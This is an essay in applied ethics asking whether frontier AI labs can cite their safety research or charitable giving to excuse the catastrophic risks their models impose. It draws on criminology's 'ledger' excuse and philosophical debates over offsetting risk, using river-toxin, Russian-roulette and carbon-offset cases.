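# Safety Spending as Moral Credit: The Ledger Excuse in Frontier AI Development

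## The ledger excuse and what it means for AI companies

The metaphor of the ledger is an excuse in which a person admits he has done something wrong, points to the good he has done elsewhere, and concludes that he is still a decent person on balance. The criminologist Carl Klockars named it in 1974 after interviewing a dealer in stolen goods, and later researchers have looked for it among ordinary workers. It matters for AI because some of the companies that build the most capable systems also warn that such systems could do great harm, and they answer criticism partly by pointing to their safety teams, published research and giving. That answer may be the ledger excuse or something better, depending on what a company means by it.

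### Vincent Swaggi's two columns

*The Professional Fence* (Klockars, 1974), which began as a thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a fence given the pseudonym Vincent Swaggi, who had successfully bought and resold stolen goods for more than twenty-five years. According to a 1974 Kirkus review, he beat thieves down on price by exploiting their ignorance of the merchandise and the market, and avoided conviction with phony bills of sale, claims of entrapment and good public relations. The reviewer also found him "relatively benign and likable", which helps make the case useful because nobody needs to suppose that his kindnesses were fake.

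Swaggi admitted that he had done some bad things, as he thought everyone had, but he insisted that a fair judge would also count the good things, and he had no doubt that the good outweighed the bad. Klockars compared this reasoning to bookkeeping, with bad deeds in one column, good deeds in the other, and a man's character determined by the balance.

Two features of this bookkeeping matter later. First, the good and bad deeds can be unrelated. A favour to a neighbour does nothing for the shopkeeper whose coat was stolen. Second, Swaggi himself chose which deeds to enter and what each was worth, and the shopkeeper had no say in either.

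### Excuses that leave the rule standing

Klockars was adding to a list that the sociologists Sykes and Matza had drawn up seventeen years earlier in *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957). They wanted to know why people break rules they believe in. They doubted a leading account of juvenile delinquency, which held that delinquents belonged to a subculture whose values inverted respectable ones. Many young offenders seemed to feel guilt or shame when caught, though Sykes and Matza conceded that the evidence for this was largely clinical impression. Offenders also often admired honest people and set limits on whom one may rob. Some held, for instance, that one doesn't steal from friends, a limit they would have had little reason to set if they thought theft was simply right.

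Sykes and Matza start their own explanation from the fact that most moral rules have exceptions. Killing is wrong, but a soldier may kill an enemy in combat, and criminal law accepts pleas of necessity, insanity and self-defence. The delinquent stretches such exceptions to cover himself, well beyond what a court or his neighbours would accept. Sykes and Matza called the results techniques of neutralization, which are justifications that let people who still accept a norm break it without feeling guilty. They listed five. An offender may deny responsibility (bad companions led him into it), deny the injury (he only borrowed the car), deny the victim (the crooked shopkeeper deserved it), condemn his condemners (the police are corrupt), or appeal to a higher loyalty (he had a duty to help a friend).

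Sykes and Matza thought that these justifications often come before the act and make it possible, rather than only soothing the offender afterwards. This part of the theory has been contested because it is hard to show which came first. Minor (1981), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, surveyed 478 students twice about the excuses they accepted and about minor misconduct such as fighting and marijuana use. The results mostly supported the theory, but accepting an excuse was more strongly associated with later misconduct among students who had already engaged in it than among those who had not. If that holds more widely, an excuse does more to keep a practice going than to start it. The order also matters less when a practice repeats, as Swaggi's did for a quarter of a century and as a company's AI model releases do, because an excuse for the last act is already in place before the next one.

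The list of five was tentative, and other researchers soon lengthened it. Kaptein and van Helvoort (2018), in *A Model of Neutralization Techniques*, collected 1,251 examples of such excuses from the academic and professional literature and sorted them into sixty types, including the ledger. They ordered the types by how much room each one leaves for a further excuse if it fails. The ledger, which claims that the wrong is "in balance", comes late among the excuses that play down breaking a norm. Someone who uses it has in effect accepted the facts and accepted that the norm applies to him. He has also passed over several easier replies, such as that others are worse, that it hardly ever happens, or that it could have been more serious.

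The ledger differs from the original five excuses because someone who uses it can accept the whole charge. He admits the wrong and denies only that it determines how he should be judged as a person. Each of the original five disputes something about the charge, whether it is the offender's part in the act, the harm, the victim's innocence, the accuser's standing or the rule's priority over other duties.

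Kaptein and van Helvoort use the category somewhat more broadly than that, and their examples show why a narrower use is better here. One is Swaggi's plea, "I've done more good than bad in my life", which is a judgment on his whole life. Another is the employee who thinks that years of hard work for a company entitle him to take some office supplies, which is a claim that a particular act is permitted. These are different claims, since a fence might be a good man on the whole and still be obliged to stop fencing. The category also includes moral licensing, the hypothesis that doing something good makes a person readier to do something bad afterwards. But that is a claim about what causes behaviour, and a man can cite his good deeds without their having any effect on what he does next.

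Calling a claim an excuse does not show that it is false, since a defendant who pleads self-defence may have been attacked. Sykes and Matza expressly set validity aside when they discussed the denial of responsibility and the condemnation of the condemners, and asked only how each excuse deflects blame.

### From a fence to a frontier lab

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. An AI model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT.

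Much of the technical work at such a company is capabilities work, which is research and engineering meant to make models able to do more, such as write longer programs or work for hours without supervision. Safety work is research, testing, security and monitoring meant to reduce the harm that models may do. It includes checking before release whether a model will help someone make a weapon, training it to refuse, protecting its files from theft, and watching for misuse after release. Both definitions go by the work's purpose, which may differ from its effect, and the two kinds of work are not always easy to separate.

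The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have themselves called the danger serious. In May 2023 they signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their reasons fall into two broad groups. Someone might use a very capable model to design a biological weapon or attack computer networks. Or a system might pursue goals its makers never intended, and be capable enough that they could not correct it or switch it off. In either case, most of the people in danger would be outsiders who never agreed to the risk. Philosophers use the term "risk imposition" for exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. For example, a driver who speeds past a school imposes a risk on the children even if none of them is hurt.

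There are two places where the comparison with Swaggi might break down.

One difference is that Swaggi was a person and a lab is a company. A company has no conscience, but the people who work in it do, and Sykes and Matza wrote about neutralizing the disapproval of others as well as self-blame. The idea grew out of earlier research on white-collar offenders rather than teenage gangs, as Kaptein and van Helvoort recount. Those offenders included managers who talked themselves into crimes and embezzlers who told themselves that they had only borrowed the money. A chief executive, an engineer deciding whether to take a job and a spokesman facing reporters could all use the ledger excuse, though not necessarily for the same purpose.

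The other, more basic difficulty is that Swaggi conceded he had done wrong, whereas a lab's leaders concede that their technology is dangerous. Surgeons impose serious risks too, and they usually wrong nobody, because the patient has agreed and stands to gain. So the ledger excuse fits a lab only if building frontier models wrongs the people it puts at risk, or at least needs to be justified to them. A lab's leaders may well reject that premise. If they do, they may not be citing safety spending to offset a wrong, and it would be unfair to assume they are without looking at what the spending is supposed to show.

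### Three claims in the same words

Suppose a critic accuses a lab of endangering the public, and the lab's chief executive replies that the company takes safety seriously and spends heavily on it. That reply could mean at least three things, each of which needs different evidence. The sample sentences below are invented.

A company that cites its safety work could be making a claim of mitigation, which means making a risky activity less dangerous. For example, a company might say, "Our safety team spent four months training this model to refuse requests for help with weapons, and it now refuses nearly all of them." This is a claim about the product, and outsiders can check it, at least in principle, by testing the model with and without its safeguards. If it is true, the public faces a smaller risk than it would have from the same model without that training. The company isn't asking for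 credit to set against a harm, any more than a carmaker is when it fits better brakes. Some risk will remain, and a mitigation claim gives no reason to accept it.

The lab could instead compare its conduct with a baseline, the alternative course of action against which one judges whether an act raises risk: "If we dropped out of the race tomorrow, less careful companies would build the same systems within months, and everyone would be worse off." The lab can make this reply even if its product is as dangerous as the critic fears, because it is claiming that the world would be more dangerous without it. Testing a model can't settle that claim, which depends on how rivals would behave, how much sooner dangerous systems arrive because one more strong competitor is in the race, and whether the lab really is more careful. If the claim is correct, though, the lab has a serious defence, because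 its presence in the race has not raised the overall risk.

Criminologists recognize a less respectable version of the baseline claim, the argument that someone else would do the deed anyway, and in a worse way. Kaptein and van Helvoort group this argument with comparisons to other wrongdoers, not with the ledger. They place the plea of necessity, that no acceptable alternative existed, among the excuses that blame circumstances. A lab that says it must build because others will is therefore not using the ledger, though its argument may have other faults.

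Only the last reading is the ledger excuse: "Our models do put people at some risk, but look at the research we have given away and the money we have donated to public health. On the whole, we are one of the good companies." The good works leave the risk unchanged. The speaker weighs them against it to reach a conclusion about the company's standing, much as Swaggi did about his own.

A rough way to tell the claims apart is to imagine removing the good act the company cites. The model would be more dangerous without its safety training, so the training is mitigation. It would be just as dangerous without the donation to public health, so the donation can only be a ledger entry. Testing a baseline claim requires imagining the whole lab gone and asking what its competitors would do next.

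The same work can fall under any of these headings, so the phrase "safety spending" is ambiguous. Suppose a lab publishes a method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users. If the lab applies the method to its own model and fixes what it finds, that is mitigation. If it argues that rivals adopt such methods only because a safety-minded company is at the frontier publishing them, it is making a baseline claim. If it leaves its own model unchanged and cites the paper whenever someone raises the danger, it is using the ledger excuse. A company can also switch between these readings as questions get harder. When asked about the risk its safeguards leave, it can point to what its rivals would do, and when asked about those rivals, it can point to the good it has done.

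When a lab makes the ledger claim, we can ask whether the credit is real, that is, whether the company spent the money and whether the research reduced anyone's danger. We can also ask whether claiming the credit changes how the company behaves. It might make its people readier to take the next risk, or it might hold them to the reputation they have advertised. But even if every kindness in Swaggi's good column was genuine, the shopkeeper was still missing a coat. Similarly, neither answer about the lab settles whether real credit could justify exposing other people to the risk.

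## Philosophical argument: can reducing one risk cancel another?

A lab accused of endangering the public can reply that its safety research removes as much danger as its models add. This is a better reply than Swaggi's, because his favours to a neighbour did nothing for the shopkeeper, whereas the lab claims to make up for one risk by reducing another, perhaps to the same people. The reply appeals to offsetting, which means leaving a risk or harm in place and doing a separate good meant to cancel it. Philosophers have mostly debated offsetting in the context of climate change, asking whether someone may take a flight and then pay for enough trees to absorb the carbon dioxide.

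Barry and Cullity (2021), in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, ask in general terms whether a pair of acts is permissible when one imposes a risk that would be excessive on its own and the other reduces the risk by the same amount. They answer that some such pairs are permissible and others are not, and they try to explain the difference.

### Boating on a poisoned river

Barry and Cullity's cases take place on a river with a town downstream. *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* (Berkey, 2024) gives the following version before criticising their account. A man called A takes a boat trip that releases 100 units of a toxin into the water, enough to cause an average of one cancer death in the town. During the trip, he also runs an extractor that removes 100 units of the toxin from the river. The townspeople face the same risk as if he had stayed at home, and Barry and Cullity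 conclude that he may take the trip.

They call their criterion the Principle of Aggregate Risk-Imposition. As Berkey describes the account, they take everything A does together and compare it with what would have happened otherwise. They think one baseline is not enough for this comparison, so a set of acts passes only if it imposes no excessive risk relative to any of four baselines. Passing shows only that nobody can object to the risk. The acts could still be wrong for other reasons, as a trip in a stolen boat would be.

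The Standard Baseline is the risk people would face if A did none of the acts in question. Boating with the extractor running meets this baseline, because the river ends up as clean as if A had done neither.

Suppose, though, that the townspeople had pooled their money and hired A to remove 100 units. He removes them, then goes boating and puts 100 units back. The river is as it was before he acted, so he meets the Standard Baseline, yet he has cheated his customers, because he already owed them the removal. Barry and Cullity therefore add a Moralized Baseline, which is the risk people would face if A did only what he was independently obliged to do. Compared with that cleaner river, his boating adds 100 units.

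In the contested case, a neighbour, Ned, plans a boat trip that would also release 100 units. A pays Ned to stay at home and then goes boating himself, without an extractor. Ned would have polluted the river just as much if A had done nothing, so A's conduct is acceptable under the Standard Baseline. It is also acceptable under the Moralized Baseline, provided A had no duty to pay Ned to stay at home. Barry and Cullity nevertheless think A acts wrongly. They explain this with an Attributional Baseline, the risk people would face without Ned's trip or anything A does. Compared with that baseline, A has added 100 units. Their remaining baseline combines the others, for cases that mix these features.

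Running the extractor is an example of sequestering, which means removing as much of a hazard from the world as one adds. Paying Ned is an example of forestalling, which means preventing someone else from adding a hazard. A passenger who pays for trees to absorb her share of a flight's carbon dioxide is sequestering. If she instead buys cleaner cooking stoves for people who would otherwise have burned more fuel, she is forestalling. Both may leave the same amount of carbon dioxide in the air, but on this account only the trees could make her flight permissible.

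### Storms that hit different people

Stefánsson (2022), in *Should I offset or should I do more good?*, doubts that even planting trees can make up for emitting greenhouse gases. He starts from the idea that we owe the duty not to harm to particular people, so protecting one person cannot make up for injuring another. Weather is so sensitive to small changes that a Sunday drive could cause a storm. Trees that absorb the same amount of gas could prevent a drought somewhere else years later, but that would not help the people caught in the storm. The driver has therefore failed in his duty to them, even though the total expected harm may be no higher than if he had stayed at home.

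Stefánsson allows an exception. Suppose the driver's neighbour is about to drive the same circuit, at the same speed, in a similar car, and the driver pays him not to. Then any harm the payment prevents may be the same harm, to the same people, that the driver's own exhaust would have caused. This case has the same structure as Ned's, so the offset that best survives Stefánsson's objection is of a kind that Barry and Cullity reject.

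Barry and Cullity's reply, *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?* (2022), distinguishes changing who gets hurt from worsening someone's prospect. By a prospect, they mean the possible outcomes, how much harm each contains, and how probable each is. They imagine a lottery in which each person has a numbered ball in a bag, and the person whose number is drawn suffers a harm. If a hundred people are in the lottery, someone who shakes the bag just before the draw has a 99 per cent chance of changing the victim. But everyone's chance of being harmed is one in a hundred both before and after the shake, so shaking the bag imposes no risk on anyone.

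Barry and Cullity make the same point with three boaters. Meg runs a toxin extractor as she goes. Peg rows, and her oars stir the toxin about, which may change who swallows it. Neither increases anyone's risk of harm. Greg takes his motor boat out on one river and runs his extractor in another, and it is hard to see how he could justify this to the town he has endangered. Stefánsson thinks that people who offset their emissions are often like Greg. Barry and Cullity think offsetters can be like Meg, because when they act, nobody can identify a group that the emissions and the trees together make more likely to suffer. The relevant probabilities are those supported by evidence the agent ought to know about. *Another Shake of the Bag* (Barry and Cullity, 2025) defends the lottery example again, after Stefánsson and Willners criticised it.

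This is a good answer to a complaint about risk, but only if the reduction comes soon enough. Barry and Cullity concede that the trees usually come later than the exhaust, so offsetting tends to leave earlier people a little worse off and later people a little better off. They think the effect is tiny. The philosopher John Broome estimated that a lifetime's emissions shorten other people's lives by about six months in total. The gas does its harm over more than a thousand years, so if the offsets lag by one year, only a thousandth of the harm goes uncovered, or about four hours of life. *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* (2024) gives the delay more weight because it can increase the risk, and argues that not emitting at all is a defensible default.

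Byrne, in *Increasing the Risk That Someone Will Die*, instead distinguishes raising the risk that someone will die from raising the risk that one will kill him oneself. Suppose a gunslinger is about to play Russian roulette with Ben, with four bullets in an eight-chamber revolver. Annie swaps the gun for a six-chamber revolver, still with four bullets, and then steals one of them. Ben's chance of dying rises from four in eight to four in six, then falls to three in six, the same as at the start. Byrne thinks Annie has not wronged Ben, even if the gun goes off. Now suppose she fires a bullet into the air and stops someone else from firing one. Ben, who is walking nearby, is in no more danger than before. But if Annie's bullet lands on his head, she has killed him, and the shot she prevented does not change that. Byrne applies the same reasoning to a boater whose toxin poisons someone, even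 though she later filters an equal amount out of the lake.

He also thinks the reduction must come before the danger has passed. If Annie steals bullets from one gunslinger, who fires in the morning and misses, she cannot treat the theft as permission to hand a different gunslinger a deadlier revolver in the afternoon.

### Ned's price

Berkey agrees that A may not simply take Ned's place on the river, but for a different reason. He objects that A uses Ned's bad intention to justify a trip that nobody should take. This is clearest if toxin extractors do not exist, because then no one may go boating. An afternoon on the water is not worth a stranger's death, and Ned's plan to go anyway cannot make the trip permissible for A.

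But suppose extractors do exist, the river already holds 1,000 units of toxin, and removing 100 units costs $100. Ned will stay at home for $50. A could spend his $100 on extraction, which leaves 1,100 units in the river because Ned's boating adds another 100. Or he could pay Ned $50 and spend the other $50 removing 50 units, which leaves 1,050. Both plans cost A the same, and the townspeople have every reason to prefer the second. Yet the Attributional Baseline permits only the first, because A gets no credit for keeping Ned at home and the second plan removes only half of what A released.

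Berkey argues instead that someone who imposes a risk must spend at least what it would cost to sequester all of it, and spend it in whatever way leaves people safest. His principle is that one person's wrongdoing should not make it cheaper for another to impose risks permissibly. Carbon offsets are cheap largely because so few people buy them, so he thinks conscientious travellers ought to pay what offsets would cost if everyone who should buy them did.

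The comparison of $100 plans is a convincing reason not to treat forestalling as worthless. But the alternative gives a price only where sequestering is possible. Where it isn't, Berkey would forbid A's trip, just as Barry and Cullity do. This matters for AI because nobody has a way to remove the extinction risk they add.

### What kind of offset is safety work?

Much of a lab's safety spending mitigates risks from its own models, so justifying it requires no theory of offsetting. Examples include training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons and guarding the model's files against theft. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would add 5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe without safeguards and adds 2 points with them. The lab must justify those 2 points. It cannot also subtract the 3 points it avoided from the 2 it added and claim to have made the world 1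 point safer, just as A could not claim credit for toxin that a leakier boat would have spilled.

Publishing a safety method that rivals adopt is close to forestalling, because it prevents danger that the rivals would otherwise have created. The case differs from Ned's because a rival that adopts the method usually still releases its model, only a safer one, as if A had given Ned a cleaner engine. The cooking stoves are a better comparison, and they also count as forestalling. Under the Attributional Baseline, the lab gets no credit, because the comparison leaves out the rivals' danger.

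Berkey's worry also applies to someone who gives away clean engines, though that may seem harsh. The more careless a lab's rivals are, the more danger its published method can prevent. So a lab that treats publishing as an offset can allow itself more risk when its competitors behave worse.

The closest equivalent to an extractor may be a lab that uses its own models to find and repair flaws in widely used software. These flaws already exist, and many were introduced by programmers who had nothing to do with AI. But a flaw does no harm until an attacker exploits it, so repairing it also forestalls an attack. The harms must match in severity, too. Fixing a flaw that could have let thieves steal card numbers does not restore the prospects of people whom the same lab has exposed to a small chance of dying in an engineered epidemic. And if the lab's own model would help attackers find the flaws,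 repairing them only mitigates the risk from that model and leaves no surplus to offset other risks.

The lab must not already owe the work, whatever the work is. If the lab took donations on the understanding that it would do safety research for the public, or promised a government that it would, it is in the same position as A after the townspeople have paid him.

If few other companies repair flaws or study safety, the easiest improvements are still available, and a lab can reduce a lot of risk for little money. Berkey's reasoning about carbon offsets implies that the lab ought to spend what the same reduction would cost if every company did its share.

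### When everyone lives downstream

Stefánsson's objection is much weaker for the worst outcomes. A storm and a drought strike different places, but an AI system that killed everyone would kill the same people whichever lab had built it. Suppose a lab's own models add 2 points to that danger, and its published research takes 2 points off the danger from rivals. Then the lab endangers and protects every person alive by the same amount, and nobody's prospects are worse. This is in effect the case of the neighbour who agrees not to drive, extended to everyone alive. It is also forestalling, so a lab that answers Stefánsson this way still has to answer Barry and Cullity.

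Some of the harms people fear from AI are spread less evenly. A model might help someone attack hospitals in one country while the lab's research protects banks in another, and then the lab is in Greg's position. Often the people put at risk and the people protected will partly overlap. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) argues that even when offsetting meets only some of our duties to particular people, we have a stronger reason to offset than to give to a more effective charity. If that is right, a lab has more reason to reduce the dangers faced by the people it has put at risk than to do a larger good for others. But doing so does not meet its duty to all of the people it has put at risk.

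Timing also affects who bears the risk and who benefits. If a lab adds 2 points of risk spread evenly over ten years, and its research takes three years to have any effect (these figures are also invented), nothing offsets the risk added in those three years. That comes to 0.6 of a point, or 30 per cent of the total, compared with the thousandth that Barry and Cullity calculated for carbon. An old woman might live through the dangerous years and die before the safer ones, while a child born afterwards would get only the benefit. If the catastrophe came in the second year, nobody would be left for the research to protect.

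Byrne's distinction would still apply even if the risks matched person by person and year by year. Part of the danger a lab adds is that its own model will kill people, which resembles Annie's bullet falling out of the sky. Another part is that its presence makes competitors hurry, so one of their models is more likely to kill people, which resembles swapping the gunslinger's revolver. On this view, the danger from speeding up the race is easier for a lab to offset than the danger from its own product.

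Misuse of the model by a customer is harder to classify. Byrne thinks a stagehand who loads a prop gun with live rounds is a killer, even though the actor pulls the trigger. But the actor doesn't know about the rounds, whereas a terrorist who misuses a model knows what he is doing. Byrne offers no general test for such cases and doubts that anyone will find one.

### Two points added, two points removed

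Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the next twenty years is 10 per cent if a certain lab does nothing. The lab adds 2 percentage points by building frontier models, counting both the risk from its own models after safeguards and the risk from making rivals hurry. Its published safety research removes 2 points. For simplicity, assume that these effects add up and that the research does not also make models more capable, though some safety research does.

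| What the lab does | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Builds frontier models without the research | 12% |
| Builds frontier models and does the research | 10% |
| Does the research without building frontier models | 8% |

The lab has added no risk compared with doing nothing, so it passes by the Standard Baseline. But it has made the catastrophe 2 percentage points more likely than if it had done the research and stayed out of the race. In a world of eight billion people, that is 160 million expected deaths.

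In *No Special Morality for Carbon Emitting*, Hill uses this kind of comparison to argue against Barry and Cullity. He imagines three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it the pleasure of a martini. Button B gives the same pleasure but causes one expected cancer death in a neighbouring community. Button C prevents one expected death there. A person can press C with either A or B, but can't press both A and B. Pressing B and C leaves the expected number of deaths unchanged, but Hill thinks it is clearly wrong, because pressing A and C would have given the same pleasure and prevented one expected death.

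In a more shocking case, someone fires into a crowd to see how a gun works, after switching on a device that dissolves other people's bullets in mid-air. For each person he kills, the device saves another. He should obviously have used the device without shooting. Hill says the same about A and his extractor, so he rejects even the case that Barry and Cullity accept, as does Berkey.

Barry and Cullity have a partial defence, since they never claimed that a boater who removes his own toxin is beyond criticism. They say that someone who emits and offsets must still explain why he didn't enjoy himself in a way that emitted less and spend the money he saved on doing good. *Carbon Offsetting* (2024) goes further and argues that avoiding emissions is morally better than offsetting them, even if the net result were the same. It is still disputed whether the people at risk have a complaint against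 someone who passes up the better alternative, or whether he only could have been more generous.

The lab might say that it had no duty to do any research, so it was free to do nothing, and everyone is as safe as if it had. Hill would answer that we do have a duty to reduce a deadly risk when doing so requires no sacrifice, such as when someone only has to flip a switch, and that the Moralized Baseline should include this duty. Research is expensive, so the lab can fairly object to the comparison with a switch. Its argument is weaker if it adds that it would do the research only if it could also develop the models. A could likewise announce that he will run his extractor only if he may also go boating. That shows what he is willing to do, but he could still run the extractor and stay ashore. The lab could also do the research without developing the models, even if it is unwilling to.

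The argument so far has also assumed that the lab's numbers are correct. Instruments can measure the toxin in a river, but a 2-point reduction in catastrophe risk has to be estimated, usually by the lab that claims it, much as Swaggi set the value of his own good deeds. Barry and Cullity's test depends on what the evidence supports. If a lab has good evidence that it adds danger and only hopes that its research removes as much, it has worsened people's prospects, even if that hope later turns out to be correct.

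### Does the research need frontier models?

Some labs, including Anthropic, argue that useful safety research requires access to the most capable models. A weak model cannot keep up a long deception or give expert help with a pathogen, so researchers who have only weak models cannot test defences against either. If all the valuable research is like this, the 8 per cent row does not belong in the table, because the lab never had the option of doing the research without building. It could only do both or do nothing, and the risk is 10 per cent in either case.

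Even if this argument succeeded completely, it would show only that the lab in the example had not passed up a safer course. The lab's existence still would not have made anyone safer. To show that it should build, the lab would have to claim that its research removes more risk than its models add.

The argument is also unlikely to hold for all safety research, because people can learn a good deal from older models and from models that other companies have published. What matters is the share of the benefit that depends on building. Call the risk that building adds *r*, the total reduction from the research *s*, and the share of that reduction which researchers could achieve without building *f*. A lab that builds changes the risk by *r* − *s*. One that only does research changes it by −*fs*. Building is the safer course only if

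*r* < (1 − *f*)*s*,

which means that the added risk must be smaller than the part of the benefit that only building makes possible.

In the original example *r* and *s* are both 2, so the condition fails whatever *f* is. If three quarters of the research could be done without building, staying out would bring the risk down to 8.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for doing both. But a lab with better research could meet the condition. Suppose its research removes 5 percentage points of risk, and half of that benefit depends on building. Building would then bring the risk down to 7 per cent, and staying out would bring it down to 7.5 per cent. If two thirds of the benefit were available without building, staying out would be safer, at about 6.7 per cent. Evidence that a lab's research is valuable therefore doesn't settle the dispute, because the answer depends on how much of the benefit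 requires building, and nobody knows how to measure that.

Also, research that needs a frontier model doesn't necessarily require building one. An outside group could study a lab's model under contract, or the lab's own safety researchers could join a company that has already built one. Outsiders often get less access than employees and may be unable to look inside a model or retrain it. That is a real obstacle, but labs decide how much access to give. If a lab keeps outsiders away from its models and then argues that only labs can do the research, its own policy is part of the reason. A lab has a better case if it would gladly study a competitor's model but the competitor has refused access.

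The argument becomes somewhat circular when all the labs make it together, because much of the danger that frontier research addresses comes from frontier models. If nobody built them, there would be much less need to learn how to control them. So the argument also depends on the premise that somebody will build them anyway. This baseline claim about rivals brings back the question of how much one more competitor speeds up the race.

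The argument is strongest when someone must add a small risk to prevent a much larger one. Suppose there are no extractors, five of A's neighbours are about to go boating, and A can reach them only in his own motor boat. If he goes out and persuades all five to stay ashore, he releases 100 units of toxin and prevents 500. Under the Attributional Baseline he acts wrongly, because preventing his neighbours' toxin does not count in his favour. Berkey notes that Barry and Cullity suggest at one point that forestalling might be justified if it is necessary to reduce the overall risk. But when they discuss a case where it does reduce the overall risk, they conclude that this is not enough to justify the risk the agent imposes. A also seems to act wrongly under Berkey's own rule, since nothing could have sequestered the toxin he released. Yet if he had stayed at home, four more people would be likely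 to die, so it is very hard to believe that he should have.

Berkey's work provides a basis for a better answer. He grants that one person's wrongful intention can sometimes permit another to do what would otherwise be wrong, as when a bystander uses force to stop a murder. The victim's interests, not the bystander's, justify the force. A lab could claim to be in the same position if its research prevented more danger than its models added, nobody could do that research more safely, and it built no more than the research required.

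That last condition is hard to meet. Once A has spoken to the fifth neighbour, he has no reason to stay out on the water. Similarly, a lab that needs a frontier model to study doesn't obviously need to be the first to have one, or to sell it to millions of people. The lab may answer that the sales pay for the research, but it would then have to show that no government, donor or safer line of business could pay instead.

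## Philosophical argument: can unrelated good pay for imposed risk?

Safety research is at least aimed at the kind of danger a lab adds to. A lab that paid for malaria nets and cited them as compensation for that danger would be making a bolder claim, that helping some people can make up for a different kind of risk to others.

John, Askell and Wilkinson, in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, show how far this is from ordinary amends. In their example, Hiroki drops a brick over Gemma's foot. If he catches it in time, he prevents the harm. If it breaks a bone and he pays her hospital bills, he compensates her, though he has still wronged her. He could instead give the money to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet, which would spare other people a similar injury, or to UNICEF, which would help other people in other ways. The malaria nets are like the gift to UNICEF. John and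 colleagues call such offsets "off-target" and know of no practice popularly described as offsetting that works this way. Even parodies of offsetting address the same kind of harm, such as a website that offered to offset infidelity by paying somebody else to be faithful.

They also doubt that similarity matters much in itself. A person who has injured someone's foot may have a special reason to show that he takes foot injuries seriously, partly because this encourages others to do the same. But saving a bricklayer's toes benefits someone other than Gemma, just as feeding a child through UNICEF does.

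### A murder for $334,000

Scott Alexander's January 2015 post *Ethics Offsets*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, starts with easy cases. In one, a tourist wants to visit a dictatorship but worries that her money will prop up the regime. She goes, and donates enough to the regime's opponents and victims that the country's oppressed people would rather she did both than neither. Alexander sees nothing wrong with that.

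Alexander's hard case is a murder. He took $3,340 as the average cost of saving a life through global health charities, multiplied it by a hundred to be safe, and imagined a millionaire who has $334,000 to spare and wants to kill a man he strongly dislikes. The killing will look like a heart attack, so it will frighten nobody and waste no police time. The victim has no family or friends. The killer is terminally ill, so he will not live to be corrupted by the murder. If any side effects remain, he can pay for those with a gift to the police and a tax cut for nervous residents. If someone objects that the lives he saves are far away, he can save ten local people instead. The best objection Alexander could find was that the killer crosses a line which less scrupulous people might then cross without offsetting the harm, and he suspected that the killer could offset that too.

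Almost everyone will still think the murder is wrong. One difference from the tourist's trip is that the people her visit might hurt would accept the whole package, and the murdered man would not. A lab's gift to charity is closer to the murder in this respect, since most of the people its models endanger get nothing from the gift.

Alexander later drew a different line in Slate Star Codex's *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017). He distinguishes making the world worse from breaking the rules that members of a community trust one another to keep, and concludes that people can offset only the first. If someone builds a power plant that emits a million tons of carbon a year and prevents 1.1 million tons elsewhere, nobody should mind. But if someone spits in a stranger's face, donating to a campaign against spitting doesn't make it acceptable, even though the harm is trivial. Alexander makes an exception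 when the gain is enormous, such as when a murder would cure all cancer forever.

There is a familiar rule against putting strangers in serious danger without a good reason. This counts against a lab that might say it is like the power plant because no familiar rule forbids training a large AI model. Alexander's test also depends on what people already expect of one another, which makes it a poor guide to a technology so new that few expectations have formed.

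### Every wrong for sale, or a sharp line

In John and colleagues' version of the murder case, Marvin, who loves fires, burns down a house with a family of six inside, then pays for fire safety in poor countries and prevents at least as many deaths. They ask whether any theory could permit ordinary offsets and still condemn him, and answer by proving that the following five claims cannot all be true.

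1. At least one act that would otherwise be wrong becomes permissible if the agent also does some good for people other than the victims.
2. Some acts are so wrong that no such offset could make them permissible.
3. If an offset exists for one wrong, then an offset, perhaps a larger one, exists for any wrong that is only negligibly worse.
4. If one wrong is at least as serious as a second, and the second at least as serious as a third, then the first is at least as serious as the third.
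5. Between any two wrongs that clearly differ in seriousness, there is a possible wrong of intermediate seriousness.

The proof starts with an act that we can offset, according to the first claim. By the fourth and fifth claims, a chain of possible acts, each only slightly worse than the one before, leads from this act to the worst atrocity imaginable. By the third claim, if we can offset one act in the chain, we can offset the next. Repeating this step shows that we can offset the atrocity, which contradicts the second claim. Anyone who accepts the first claim must therefore accept either that every wrong can be offset, however grave, or that offsets suddenly stop working at some point in the chain.

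The second option looks strange in a concrete case. It might mean that giving $10,000 to a workplace safety group makes up for breaking a colleague's arm, while not even millions would make up for breaking it very slightly more brutally. A defender of offsets could say that the chain has a natural gap, because murder is far worse than anything short of it. John and colleagues reply that risky acts fill the gap. Some acts have a probability of being a murder and are otherwise harmless. As that probability rises from zero to certainty, the wrong presumably becomes gradually more serious. This reply matters for AI because a lab imposes a probability of death on the public. The lab cannot easily claim that risks belong to a milder category than killings, and that only killings cannot be offset.

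The third claim is open to doubt, however. It has the same form as the ancient puzzle in which taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so that a single grain must be a heap too. Most people conclude that heaps have blurred edges, and the limit of what we can offset may be blurred as well. Nor does the price have to leap from $10,000 to infinity. If *w* is the seriousness of a wrong and *L* is the level at which offsets stop working, the required offset might grow in proportion to

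1 / (*L* − *w*).

It would then rise without limit as *w* approached *L*, and offsetting wrongs just below *L* would already take more good than anyone could do. The third claim would still be false, but the line would look much less arbitrary. John and colleagues prefer to give up the first claim and accept that people who fly and offset their emissions have acted wrongly.

None of this helps a lab much, because some cases fall clearly on the far side of even a blurred line. The lab can say that it doesn't intend anyone's death, but neither does Marvin, who only wants a fire. Its better argument is that deaths are much less likely in its case. That argument depends on the size of the risk, which a donation to charity doesn't reduce.

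### If only the total counts

Consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their outcomes are, are the natural defenders of the ledger. *Can we offset immorality?* (Askell, 2016) sets out their best case. Suppose that eating a steak does 10 units of harm to some future cow, and that a $50 gift to an animal charity does 50 units of good. Doing both leaves the world better off than doing neither. And if outcomes are all that matter, the good need not go to animals. A $30 gift to a charity for humans that does 50 units of good would work just as well for less money.

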